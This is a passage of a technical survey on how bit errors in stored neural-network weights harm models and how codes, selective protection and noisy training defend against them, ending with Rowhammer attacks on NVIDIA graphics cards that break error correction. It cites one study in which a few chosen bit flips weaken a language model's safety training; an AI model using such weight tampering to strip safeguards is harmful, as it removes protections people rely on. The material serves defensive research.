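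Compressing weights to about four bits each creates a different problem, because many weights then depend on shared numbers. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares storage formats for one weight matrix of Llama-3-8B, which holds 16.8 million weights. Flipping one bit changed one weight in BF16 and 70 in AWQ, a common compression method. Some newer formats rebuild weights from the seed of a random-number generator. In simulations where the error spread to later blocks of weights, one flip altered 44% of the matrix in one such format and 99.99% in another. The experimenters chose these faults rather than drawing them at random, so the results show how far an error can spread in each format but not how often a random flip would ruin the model.

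### What an injected error rate leaves out

The 5.2% failure rate of OPT-125M applies only to copies in which 3 bits in 10,000 are already wrong. The chance of failure in service is

Σ P(error rate p occurs) × P(failure at error rate p),

summed over all possible error rates. Fault injection measures the second factor, and only records from working computers can supply the first. If one computer in a million ever reached this error rate, the overall chance of such a failure would be about one in 19 million.

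Experimenters often choose high error rates because failures at realistic ones would be too rare to observe. With 180 critical bits, OPT-125M would fail about once in 5,600 trials at p = 10⁻⁶, so 500 trials would probably produce no failures. Extrapolating from higher rates requires an assumption about how failures arise. The one-in-5,600 estimate would be too high if some failures needed several flips together, because such combinations become rare much faster as p falls.

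Treating flips as independent is also a simplification. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent faults in graphics processors during training, avoids it for this reason by deriving its errors from simulated hardware faults that escape the chip's own checks. The study found that the corruption can form structured patterns across neighbouring values. If flips in memory also occur in clusters, the same average error rate leaves more copies of the model untouched and damages the others more heavily. A test with independent flips could therefore overestimate or underestimate the failure rate.

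### Comparing noisy weights with noisy inputs and labels

A direct test of whether models tolerate noise less well in their weights than elsewhere would add errors to the inputs, labels and stored weights of the same model. No published experiment appears to do this on a fair common scale.

The comparison between weights and intermediate results is the most closely matched in scale. Huang, Di and Li flipped one bit in either a weight or an intermediate result in the same models. When the error was introduced as the model read the prompt, accuracy on HumanEval was 38.2% with a wrong weight and 40.2% with a wrong intermediate result. They explain that a wrong weight affects every later token, while a wrong intermediate result may not change any. On science questions, a wrong intermediate result did more harm than a wrong weight if it occurred just as the model produced its answer (73.4% accuracy,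 against 75.8%). The persistence of weight errors made them more harmful only when the model had more text to write.

Borras and colleagues introduced noise of a known strength at successive points in a network, from input to output, and measured the level at which accuracy halved. Networks generally tolerated more noise in the middle than at the input. This does not establish that inputs are more sensitive, because signals differ in size from layer to layer and the noise entered the signals instead of the stored weights. Borras and colleagues also warn against comparing their figures across types of noise. For one network on CIFAR-10, accuracy halved at 1.62 for noise added to the signal, which is an absolute amount, and at 0.625 for noise that multiplied the signal, which is a fraction of the signal's size.

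Ferianc and colleagues added noise to inputs, labels and weights as a training aid. They tuned the strength and frequency of each kind of noise for the best results, so their experiments compare the kinds at their tuned settings rather than at equal levels.

Outside such studies, researchers measure each kind of noise in its own units. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) estimates a limit on a network's squared error for a given change in the input values. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) compares weight noise with the spread of the weights, and reports near-random accuracy when the noise is much larger than that spread. Label noise is usually measured as the percentage of labels that are wrong. Units of input noise and weight noise can be converted at a network's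 first layer, where *Generalisation in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (2019) shows that resistance to input noise is equivalent to resistance to noise in the weights.

Using the same bit error rate for weights, inputs and labels would not make the comparison fair. At p = 10⁻⁶, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about one wrong bit, and the errors differ from image to image. A network with 25 million 16-bit weights has about 400 wrong bits, which stay the same for every image. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take up only 200,000 bits at four bits each, so most copies of the dataset would have no wrong labels. Real label errors come mainly from people, at rates unrelated to memory faults.

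A more useful experiment would apply each kind of noise at a realistic rate and count the model's wrong answers over its whole period of use. This would take a lot of computation, because each trial of label noise requires retraining the model, whereas a trial of weight noise only requires copying it.

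## Tests of how much protection weights need

SECDED and similar codes protect every stored bit equally, but in fault-injection experiments, errors in a small share of the bits cause most of the damage. Protecting only those bits might keep a model accurate with far fewer check bits. Researchers developed this idea for noisy inputs, where the mathematics is simpler, before applying it to weights.

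### Unequal protection for noisy features

Sala and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied classifiers with yes/no features, each of which flips with some probability ε. Their same classification probability (SCP) is

SCP = P(c(X) = c(X′)),

where X is the true input, X′ is the noisy one and c is the classifier's answer. Instead of restoring X exactly, Sala and colleagues try only to keep the answer the same, by dividing a fixed number of extra bits among the features as usefully as possible.

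They use a repetition code with a majority vote. At ε = 0.1, a vote among three copies is wrong with probability 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028, and a vote among five copies with probability 0.0086. They give two examples of a classifier with two features and four extra bits to allocate.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often feature 1 is 0 in class 0 and class 1 | 90%, 10% | 80%, 30% |
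| How often feature 2 is 0 in class 0 and class 1 | 89%, 11% | 81%, 30% |
| SCP with no protection | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| SCP with two extra bits for each feature | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| SCP with all four bits on feature 1 | 0.991 | 0.946 |
| SCP with all four bits on feature 2 | 0.900 | 0.946 |

In Example 1, feature 1 is slightly more informative, so the classifier follows it whenever the two disagree. Feature 2 never affects the answer, and protecting it achieves nothing. In Example 2, the classifier chooses class 0 only if both features are 0. An error in either feature can then change the answer, so equal shares work best, even though feature 2 is slightly more informative. (The published figures for equal shares seem a little low. A three-copy error of 0.028 gives an SCP of 0.972 in both examples, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

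For a particular input, reducing the noise can even lower the SCP. If one feature supports the classifier's answer and another opposes it, a flip in the opposing feature strengthens the answer and may offset a flip elsewhere. Extra copies of the opposing feature make this offset less likely.

On real data, unequal shares helped more when the features differed more in importance. Sala and colleagues tested movie reviews at ε = 0.2, with an average budget of nine copies per feature. Choosing the shares carefully cut the chance of a changed answer from 0.49% to 0.26% for features of mixed importance, but only from 0.38% to 0.33% for features of similar importance.

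For linear regression, Kabir and colleagues derived an exact rule. Let aⱼ be the coefficient of feature j and σⱼ² the variance of its noise. Averaging kⱼ readings divides that variance by kⱼ, so with N readings to distribute, the task is to minimise

Σ aⱼ²σⱼ²/kⱼ, subject to Σ kⱼ = N.

One more reading of feature j reduces the error by about aⱼ²σⱼ²/kⱼ². At the best allocation this gain must be the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a reading from one feature to another would help. Therefore kⱼ is proportional to |aⱼσⱼ|:

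kⱼ = N|aⱼσⱼ| / Σ|aᵢσᵢ|.

Their example has four features and 40 readings.

| Coefficient a | Noise variance σ² | Size of aσ | Exact share | Readings used | Squared error | Squared error with 10 readings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4.24 | 4.36 | 4 | 4.50 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 2 | 12.73 | 13.06 | 13 | 12.46 | 16.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 14.00 | 14.37 | 15 | 13.07 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.00 | 8.21 | 8 | 8.00 | 6.4 |
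| Total | | | | 40 | 38.03 | 44.0 |

Rounding the shares down leaves one reading over, and the third feature gains most from it. The total error is 14% lower than with equal shares, so 35 readings divided by the rule do slightly better than 40 divided equally. In a second example, where noise and importance vary more, the rule roughly halves the error.

### From features to weights

The rule also applies to a linear model with noisy weights. If weight j has noise of variance τⱼ², the noise adds an expected squared error of τⱼ² times the average of xⱼ², so the number of copies should be proportional to τⱼ times the typical size of the signal xⱼ. Weights that multiply strong signals therefore need the most protection, which fits Liu and Chen's finding that the critical bits of OPT-125M belonged to such weights. For small errors in a trained network, the curvature formula gives a similar rule.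 The expected rise in loss is ½Σ Hⱼⱼτⱼ²/kⱼ, where Hⱼⱼ is the curvature of the loss along weight j, so kⱼ should be proportional to τⱼ√Hⱼⱼ.

Repetition is less suited to stored weights than to sensor readings. Weights have a clean original, which many sensor readings lack, so an ordinary error-correcting code can protect them with much less redundancy. Storing three copies of every bit adds 200% redundancy, compared with 12.5% for SECDED.

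Squared error is also a poor guide to bit flips. A flip that turns a weight into 10³⁶ has a squared error of about 10⁷², so the rule would give almost all the available protection to the top exponent bits. But the worst a network can do is give a wrong answer, and a much smaller error may be enough to cause one. The SCP is a better measure here if it is changed so that the weight error stays the same across many inputs instead of being drawn again for each.

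### Learning which bits to protect

Huang and colleagues applied the idea directly to stored weights. Their selective protection scheme gives each layer i a mask Mᵢ, a list of yes/no choices that determines which bit positions the code covers in all of that layer's weights. The redundancy is

r = (protected bits / all bits) × (check bits per protected bit),

and the aim is to maximise the network's accuracy for a given r. One mask per layer keeps the scheme simple, since a separate mask for every weight would need a great deal of extra storage. Even so, ResNet-18 has 21 layers with trainable weights of 32 bits each, which makes 672 yes/no choices, far too many to try every combination.

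The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. One small neural network proposes a mask for each layer in turn, based on the layer's size and shape and the choice made for the previous layer. The program then corrupts the unprotected bits with random errors and measures the accuracy of the damaged ResNet-18. The reward is the change in accuracy minus a penalty for missing the target redundancy. A second small network learns to predict this reward, which helps the first improve its proposals. The cycle repeats until the results stop improving.

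The baseline protects the same number of leading bits in every layer. At a bit error rate of 1%, its accuracy dropped quickly once redundancy fell below 0.04525. With learned masks, the threshold was 0.03879, or 14.3% lower. With a code that reaches the theoretical limit of efficiency, the reduction would be 25.7%.

Most of the saving comes from the simpler decision to leave the low bits unprotected. The practical code in these tests is a BCH code, which stores 6,722 data bits in a block of 8,191 and corrects up to 115 errors. Protecting every bit would take a redundancy of about 0.219. The baseline reduces this by 79% because it protects an average of about 6.6 of each weight's 32 bits. Learning lowers that average to about 5.7 bits.

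A rough calculation suggests that decoding failures at this error rate are too common to ignore, although Huang and colleagues consider them negligible. About one block in 4,500 would contain more than 115 errors, which is too many for the decoder to correct. The selected bits of ResNet-18 fill nearly 10,000 blocks, so a typical copy would have about two blocks that the decoder cannot repair. Correcting up to 130 errors per block would almost eliminate these failures, but it would raise the redundancy of both methods by about a sixth.

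### Why the top bits are not always the most important

With floating-point weights, the learned masks often left the second and third exponent bits unprotected and protected the fourth, fifth and sixth. This seems backwards, because flipping the second bit changes the exponent by 64, while flipping the sixth changes it by only 4.

This happens because the damage depends on the direction of the flip, and some bits can usually flip in only one direction. For exponent bit i, counted from the top, a flip from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2 to the power 2⁸⁻ⁱ, while a flip from 1 to 0 only shrinks it. In ResNet-18, the second and third exponent bits are nearly always 1, so errors there mostly shrink single weights to almost zero, and the network can usually do without them. Lower exponent bits are more often 0, and a flip can then make a weight 16 or 256 times too large.

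Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by flipping bits in one direction at a time. Flipping up to 1% of the 1s to 0 barely changed accuracy, while flipping 0s to 1 sharply reduced it. Errors also did far more harm in the bits that only the learned masks protected than in the bits that only the top-bits rule protected. In an 8-bit fixed-point format, where no exponent magnifies the error, protecting the top bits worked about as well as the learned masks and sometimes better.

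In this network, the top exponent bit was always 0 and the next one always 1. A computer could therefore set both bits to their known values each time it read a weight, without any learning or check bits for them. By a rough count, this would reduce the baseline's protected bits from 6.6 per weight to 4.6, a saving of about 30%, or twice what the learned masks achieved. It would work only for networks whose weights all stay below 2 in size.

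Mubarik and colleagues fix the levels of protection in advance instead of searching for them for each model. The sign and exponent get SECDED, the higher fraction bits get a code that corrects single errors, and the lowest fraction bits get no protection. They validated the scheme in more than 870 fault-injection experiments with errors in two or three neighbouring bits. These errors can span the boundary between protected and unprotected bits, and they eliminated the resulting failures by reordering the bits in memory.

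Protecting only the sign and exponent saves less in shorter number formats, because those bits make up a larger share of each weight. If SECDED has a storage overhead of 12.5% when it covers every bit, covering only the sign and exponent reduces the overhead to 3.5% in 32-bit floating point, where they take up 9 of 32 bits, but only to 7% in BF16, where they take up 9 of 16.

When each weight is a single bit, the designer has to choose which weights to protect rather than which bit positions. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates, to find the critical weights of a binary language model. In experiments with a bit error rate of 10%, protecting between 5% and 20% of the weights almost restored the error-free accuracy of one version of the model. The paper calls these results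 an upper limit because they assume ideal protection of weights scattered throughout the model. If the critical weights followed no pattern, just recording which 5% they are would take at least 0.29 bits for every weight in the model, which is a lot when each weight is only one bit.

### Codes made of real numbers

A code can also work on the values of the weights instead of their bits. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained layer so that its weights satisfy a set of linear equations. For example, the last neuron's weights can equal minus the sum of all the other neurons' weights. Suppose three neurons have weights (2, −1), (1, 3) and (−3, −2). The weights for each input add up to zero, so the outputs must add up to zero whatever the input values are. For the input (1, 1), the outputs are 1, 4 and −5. If the first weight changes from 2 to 0.5, they add up to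 −1.5, which reveals an error. This check also detects errors in the multiplication itself, which a memory code cannot do.

Locating the error takes more equations. If a second equation multiplies each neuron's weights by a different number, the ratio of the amounts by which the two equations fail identifies the neuron. When there are many errors, Lu and colleagues look for the correction E with the smallest sum of absolute values that makes all the equations hold again. This is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, and it tends to give corrections that change only a few weights.

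One test applied the method to the 5,120 weights in the output layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy remained stable with up to 210 wrong weights. The method also worked with up to 210 errors among the roughly 200,000 weights in the first layer of a digit-recognition network. The errors were random values with a standard deviation of 2, so these tests do not cover the very large values that flipped exponent bits produce.

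The method adds no parameters, but the CIFAR-10 layer had to satisfy 1,012 equations, so training could in effect choose only about four-fifths of its weights. This did not noticeably reduce accuracy, though the test changed only one layer. The 500 random equations among them contain 2.56 million coefficients, which the computer must store or regenerate, although Lu and colleagues note that many layers can share them. Solving a linear programme also takes much more computation than decoding an ordinary binary code. If the computer rounds the weights to a short format, the equations hold only approximately, so the checks need a tolerance and very small errors will go undetected.

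Analog hardware makes such tolerances unavoidable because every stored value is slightly wrong. In *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes*, Roth, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept any error of size δ or less and try to detect or locate errors larger than some Δ. For example, if a chip computes the same number twice and each result is normally off by at most δ, the two results can differ by at most 2δ, so a larger difference reveals a fault. If only one result is faulty, an error above 3δ always causes such a difference, but one between δ and 3δ may go undetected. A better code narrows the range between δ and Δ or handles more faults at once, and the "height profile" in the title describes the trade-off between the two. *Optimal Exponent of the Single-Error Correction Threshold with Fixed Redundancy* (2026) studies how narrow that range can be when the code must correct one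 large error with a fixed amount of redundancy.

These codes generally protect the result of multiplying inputs by weights, not the stored weights. In *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (2026), the decoder returns either a warning or a list of positions that includes all the large errors, and the small errors remain.

Upadhyaya (2020), in *When Machine Learning Meets Information Theory*, used an analog code to reduce small errors in the weights. The code stores at least one redundant value for every weight, which at least doubles the storage, and combines the stored values to estimate the original weights. It improved noise tolerance by up to 5 decibels in tests on two image networks and a network that classified film reviews. At 5 decibels, a network reaches the same accuracy with about three times the noise variance, though the code did not remove all the noise.

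### Coding the inputs and layers of a network

Raviv and colleagues aim for a correct answer without repairing anything. Their CodNN method adds a redundant input to a neuron, so that the neuron gives the right answer even if one of its inputs disappears. Take a neuron with inputs of +1 or −1 that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃. This sum is always odd, so it can be as close to zero as 1 or −1. The coded neuron adds a parity input, r = x₁x₂x₃:

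sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + r).

For example, the inputs (1, −1, 1) give a sum of −1, and r is also −1, so the total becomes −2. For all eight possible inputs, the new total is either 2 or −2, with the same sign as the original sum. Losing any one term changes the total by only 1, so the sign stays the same.

The same construction works for any number of inputs if all the weights are +1 or −1. Raviv and colleagues prove that no code can provide this protection with less than one extra input, whereas duplication would need an extra copy of each input. The proof covers losing an input but not reversing one, which changes the total by 2 and can bring it to zero.

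Within a network, a circuit that calculates the parity of one layer's outputs can serve every neuron in the next layer. For the network's own inputs, Raviv and colleagues imagine adding redundancy to the physical world, such as extra markings that help a car recognise a stop sign despite a sticker. The input could then be encoded while it is still clean, before any sensor reads it. The method's main limitation is that modern networks seldom use only binary signals. Raviv and colleagues extend it to neurons with integer weights, with more overhead, but leave ReLU and other smooth or piecewise-linear activations as an open problem.

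Upadhyaya extended the idea to real-valued inputs by placing an extra coded layer between two ordinary ones. In simulations that randomly set connections to zero, the coded version was more accurate over a wide range of error rates, both on average and in the worst case. But the components had only 10 inputs. If a component also has 10 outputs, adding a coded layer of 20 neurons raises the number of connections from 100 to 400.

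A designer can also add redundancy to the model's outputs. An error-correcting output code gives each class a long pattern of +1s and −1s, and the model chooses the class whose pattern is closest to its outputs. In *HiER-BLS*, Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) added random noise to the weights of such classifiers on four image datasets. Under strong noise, lengthening the patterns kept improving accuracy beyond the length at which it had almost stopped helping without noise. On handwritten digits, however, the shortest patterns did worse under the strongest noise than the usual method of one output per class.

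### Training the model to tolerate noise

The main alternative to coding is to train a model that works despite the errors. In random weight perturbation, each training step adds fresh noise to the weights, computes an update at those noisy values, and applies it to the clean weights. This favours weights that still work well when changed slightly. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes noisy training as a common countermeasure on analog accelerators.

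Engineers have usually assumed that the noise in training should match the noise in use. Jacobson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested this assumption by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured noise relative to the largest weight in each group.

| Noise in training | Accuracy with no noise in use | With noise of 0.03 | With noise of 0.05 | With noise of 0.07 |
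|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.03 | 79.0% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.07 | 77.2% | 75.2% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

At every noise level, training with somewhat more noise than the model would be exposed to later gave the best result. The advantage over training with the same amount of noise was about 2 points at a noise level of 0.07, but only 0.4 to 0.6 points at 0.03 and 0.05. Accuracy varied by about 3 points between noise samples at the highest level, so the exact best setting is uncertain. At 0.07, the best training noise was the highest tested, and more might have worked better still.

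Their explanation is that extra noise helps the network generalise from its training images to new ones. They prove a bound of the form

average loss in use ≤ average training loss under noise σ + h(‖w‖²/σ²),

where σ is the training noise, which must exceed the noise in use, and h is an increasing function. Raising σ usually increases the first term but reduces the second, so the lowest total need not occur where the noise levels match. The bound does not show that extra noise must help, but an experiment on another image dataset supports the explanation. Networks trained at the matching noise level generally did best on the training images, while the network trained with the most noise did best on new images.

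*Variance-Aware Noisy Training* had found that matching the training noise to the device's noise worked best. The two studies differ in their networks and noise, so the best margin probably depends on the case. Jacobson and colleagues' results suggest that too little training noise does more harm than too much. Training at 0.03 for a device with noise of 0.07 loses almost 9 points compared with the best choice, while training at 0.08 for a device with noise of 0.03 loses about 1.

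Training against the worst nearby weights worked better than training against random ones when noise was mild, but worse when it was strong. At a noise level of 0.02, it reached 79.1%, compared with 77.7% for random noise. At 0.07, it reached 53.6%, compared with 61.4%. Early in training, strong worst-case errors push the network into regions where the loss is high but nearly flat, so training stalls. Increasing the errors gradually during training helped both methods and raised the best result for random noise at 0.07 to 65.3%.

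Jacobson and colleagues also simulated two kinds of analog memory. On the noisier one, accuracy was 65.6% after ordinary training and 74.3% after the best training with random noise, which recovered most of the lost accuracy but not all of it. On the quieter one, ordinary training gave 79.3%. Training with random noise lowered this slightly, while worst-case training raised it to as much as 80.8%.

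According to *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), engineers usually train networks with idealised noise because training requires calculating slopes through the noise, which is harder with the more complicated noise of real hardware. Its method uses a realistic simulation to compute the network's outputs and a simpler rule to compute the slopes. Compared with standard noisy training, this improved image classification by up to 5.3% and made training 2.2 times as fast.

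Some model designs may tolerate weight noise better than others. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds. In measurements on a cluster of 16 analog chips, the diffusion models withstood 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise. The paper attributes this to their delaying the choice of tokens until more of the context is settled, rather than to noise averaging out between rounds.

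### Cost, guarantees and unexpected noise

| Method | Main cost | Guarantee | Weakness under unexpected noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED on all bits | 12.5% extra storage for 64-bit words | repairs any single wrong bit in a word | clusters of errors |
| Selective protection | fewer check bits, but a search or a fixed rule to choose the bits | repairs only the chosen bits, up to the code's limit | errors that do harm in unprotected bits |
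| Real-number code | about a fifth of the freedom in the tested layer, and slow decoding | reliable in tests when few weights are wrong | small errors in all weights |
| CodNN parity | one extra input per neuron and a parity circuit per layer | right answer after any one lost input, for binary neurons | reversed inputs or several losses |
| Noisy training | retraining, and often 1 or 2 points of accuracy without noise | none for a particular copy of the model | noise larger or different in kind from that in training |

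An error-correcting code corrects every error up to its limit and then stops helping, as when a BCH block contains its 116th error, whereas a model trained with noise usually loses accuracy gradually as the noise grows. But training with noise of a few per cent of the largest weight does not prepare a model for a weight of 10³⁶, and training with noise that large would be useless.

A code or a range check is therefore the more natural defence for digital memory, where a few weights may become enormous. On analog hardware, training can handle the small errors and an analog code can handle the occasional large one. Jacobson and colleagues tested only small errors spread across all the weights, and Lu and colleagues tested only errors in a few weights, so neither study shows how well the combination would work.

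## Deliberate errors in simulation and in real memory

Most tests of defences for model weights use random errors. An attacker would choose the most harmful errors, so a defence that copes well with random noise may still fail against an attack. Researchers have studied deliberate errors mainly in simulation, by changing copies of a model in software. Since 2025, they have also flipped bits in the memory of real graphics cards.

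### Random and worst-case changes of the same size

Sun and colleagues compared random and worst-case errors in ResNet-34, an image network with about 22 million weights. In both cases they moved every weight up or down by the same amount. They chose each direction at random for the random errors, and chose the combination of directions that should raise the loss most for the worst-case errors.

| Change in every weight | ImageNet accuracy, random | ImageNet accuracy, worst case | CIFAR-10 accuracy, random | CIFAR-10 accuracy, worst case |
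|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | unchanged | 62.2% | unchanged | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | unchanged | 22.2% | unchanged | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. At a change of 0.001, random errors had no measurable effect, while worst-case errors lowered the network's accuracy by 50 percentage points. The worst-case figures are estimates based on the slope of the loss, so a more harmful combination of errors may exist.

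On ImageNet, random changes of 0.01 did slightly less harm than worst-case changes of 0.001 and much more than worst-case changes of 0.0001. Random changes therefore had to be between 10 and 100 times larger than worst-case changes to do the same harm. For 22 million weights, the √n formula gives a much larger factor, about 4,700. The formula compares only the slope terms, but random changes as large as 0.01 also do harm through the curvature of the loss.

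An attacker may be able to change only a few weights. When Sun and colleagues moved 100 chosen weights by 1 each, an image network's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, and a translation model's score fell from 35.3 to 0. Moving 100 random weights by the same amount made almost no difference to either model. But the same image network trained on CIFAR-10 withstood chosen changes of this size. An older type of language model was also fairly robust, with its perplexity rising only from 70 to 92 after worst-case changes of 0.01 in all its weights.

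The normalisation layers, which rescale signals, were the most sensitive parts of the image and translation networks. An error in these layers shifts many signals at once. The layers hold few weights, so strong protection for them would add little overhead.

Sun and colleagues note that an attacker needs access to a model's stored parameters to corrupt it this way, so the system's security must already have failed. Their experiments measure how much damage an attacker could do with that access, but not how likely an attacker is to get it.

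### One chosen bit in a language model

A single flipped bit is the smallest possible storage error, and SECDED would correct it. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, measured the effects of leaving such a flip uncorrected. They used three public language models and nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Each vision-language model contains one of the three language models, though later training may have changed that language model's weights.

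Wang and colleagues used five published methods to select 64 bits each in every language model, giving up to 320 candidates per model. They flipped one candidate at a time in a copy of the model with 8-bit weights, tested it, and restored the original weights. They then flipped the bits at the same positions in the vision-language models.

They measured perplexity on encyclopedia text, accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and, for the vision-language models, accuracy on 300 open-ended questions about images. They also counted how often a damaged model gave the same output to different questions. Adding up their counts across the five methods gives the following totals.

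| | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity without a flip | 8.4 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| Accuracy without a flip | 47.1% | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| Flips (of 320) that raised perplexity to 1,000 or more | 69 | 3 | 58 |
| Flips that at least halved accuracy | 2 | 3 | 120 |
| Flips that at least halved accuracy in the related vision-language models | 79 | 5–6 | 106–123 |
| Flips after which one output made up more than half of all answers | 77 | 5 | 56 |

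Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were about equally fragile when measured by perplexity. Far fewer flips halved accuracy in Llama-2-7B, but that difference comes mostly from the test. The accuracy score evidently compares only the four answer options, because some damaged models kept more than half their accuracy although their preferred output was hardly ever one of the four letters. A ruined model that guesses among four options still gets about 25% right. Llama-2-7B started at 47.1%, so it would lose 47% of its accuracy, just short of half, while Mistral-7B would lose 61%. Perplexity has no such floor. The open-ended image questions have none either, which probably explains why so many more flips halved accuracy in the vision-language models based on Llama-2-7B.

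These results are hard to reconcile with the random-flip tests of Liu and Chen, in which 8-bit Llama-2-7B kept its perplexity below 100 in 999 of 1,000 trials. One of the five selection methods found 64 bits in that model that each raised perplexity above 100 when flipped alone. At Liu and Chen's error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, at least one of those 64 bits should flip in about 19 of 1,000 trials, yet only one trial failed. The two groups may have converted the weights to 8 bits differently. Wang and colleagues use one scale factor for a whole weight matrix, so flipping a weight's sign bit changes the weight by slightly more than the size of the largest weight in the matrix. Using separate scale factors for smaller groups of weights would make most of these changes smaller.

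Gemma-2-2B was much less vulnerable than the other two models. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models differ in their unusually strong signals, but they have not tested this. Their explanation would fit the one Liu and Chen gave for their own failures.

Many of the damaged models would be easy to spot because they answered most questions with a line break, a blank or the same letter. But at least 14 flips in Llama-2-7B made one answer dominate while lowering accuracy by less than a tenth. At least 31 flips in Mistral-7B halved accuracy without making any answer dominate. An operator who monitored only accuracy or only repetition would miss some of the damage.

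Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which public language model a vision-language model contains and has that language model's weights. They don't address how the attacker would flip the chosen bit in a real computer. Their attacker wants only to make the model worse, not to obtain particular answers. Other attackers may have more specific aims, and Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2025) report in *PrisonBreak* that a small number of chosen flips can weaken a language model's safety training.

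### Bit flips in a real graphics card

Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which repeatedly accessing one row of cells disturbs nearby rows and flips some of their bits. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such flips on a graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

The researchers tested four of the card's memory banks (sections that work independently) and found eight flipped bits, each alone in its part of memory. Eight wrong bits among about four billion is a tiny error rate, but the attack could direct a flip to a bit of another user's model where it would do damage. Flipping the top exponent bit of one 16-bit floating-point weight reduced the accuracy of each of five ImageNet models to below 1%. The largest drop was from about 80% to 0.1%.

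The attacker in this experiment had no access to the victim's files and only needed to run programs on the same card, as cloud customers may do when they take turns on shared hardware. This weakens Sun and colleagues' point that an attacker must already have access to the stored parameters.

Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They could test only a few cards because manufacturers solder the memory onto the board, so each new memory sample requires buying another card.

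Error correction also stopped the attack. The A6000 has an optional SECDED code, which repaired all eight flips because no two fell in the same word. NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on. The code takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and slows models by up to 10%.

### More flips than the code can correct

In August 2026, the same University of Toronto group announced a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They first tested four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction switched off and recorded between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. Nearly all the affected 16-byte words contained only one flip, which SECDED could have corrected, but 387 words contained two flips and two words contained three.

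| Card | Flips in four banks | Words with two flips | Words with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

The researchers could repeat the experiment with error correction enabled only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented out the other three cards did not let customers enable it. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported that one day of testing on a single bank produced 11 errors that the code detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. The paper reports 94 detected errors and one silent corruption across four banks, or about one detected error per hour of attack. For the other three cards, the failure of error correction is inferred from the flips recorded with it off. That inference is strongest for the A5000,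 which produced most of the double errors and both triple errors.

Each detected error stopped every program on the A6000 until someone reset the card. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use this to keep a cloud machine out of service about 23% of the time. The silent corruption was a three-bit error that the decoder miscorrected, as in the simulations of Thunig and colleagues.

Even the detected errors caused more trouble than SECDED theory suggests. The decoder often changed additional bits in the damaged data, leaving about five wrong bits on average, and programs could keep using the data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them.

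NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer from the pattern of errors that one check byte protects each 16 bytes (128 bits) of data. Standard SECDED needs nine check bits for 128 data bits, but a byte has only eight, so NVIDIA's code must differ from it in some way.

None of the demonstrations with error correction on targeted a model's weights. Lin and colleagues showed that the attack could crash the card, and could give an ordinary program control of the host computer by corrupting the tables that record where each program's data are stored. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the silent error as "a wrong weight nobody will find". The worry is reasonable, since weights fill much of the memory on a card that runs a large model, but it is the journalist's inference, not a result of the experiment.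 Comparing the weights with a saved copy would reveal the error.

Lin and colleagues found no flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30. These include some cards with GDDR6 memory and others with GDDR6X or HBM2. They warn that a different attack might still succeed on these cards. The paper lists no tests of HBM3 or GDDR7, which many newer cards use. Both have an additional error-correcting code inside the memory chips, which should hide single flips but may not stop several at once.

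NVIDIA has since broadened its advice. According to OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers that passed the guidance on to its members, NVIDIA still recommends turning on error correction but no longer treats it as sufficient alone. Operators should also:

- limit which parts of the host computer's memory the graphics card can reach
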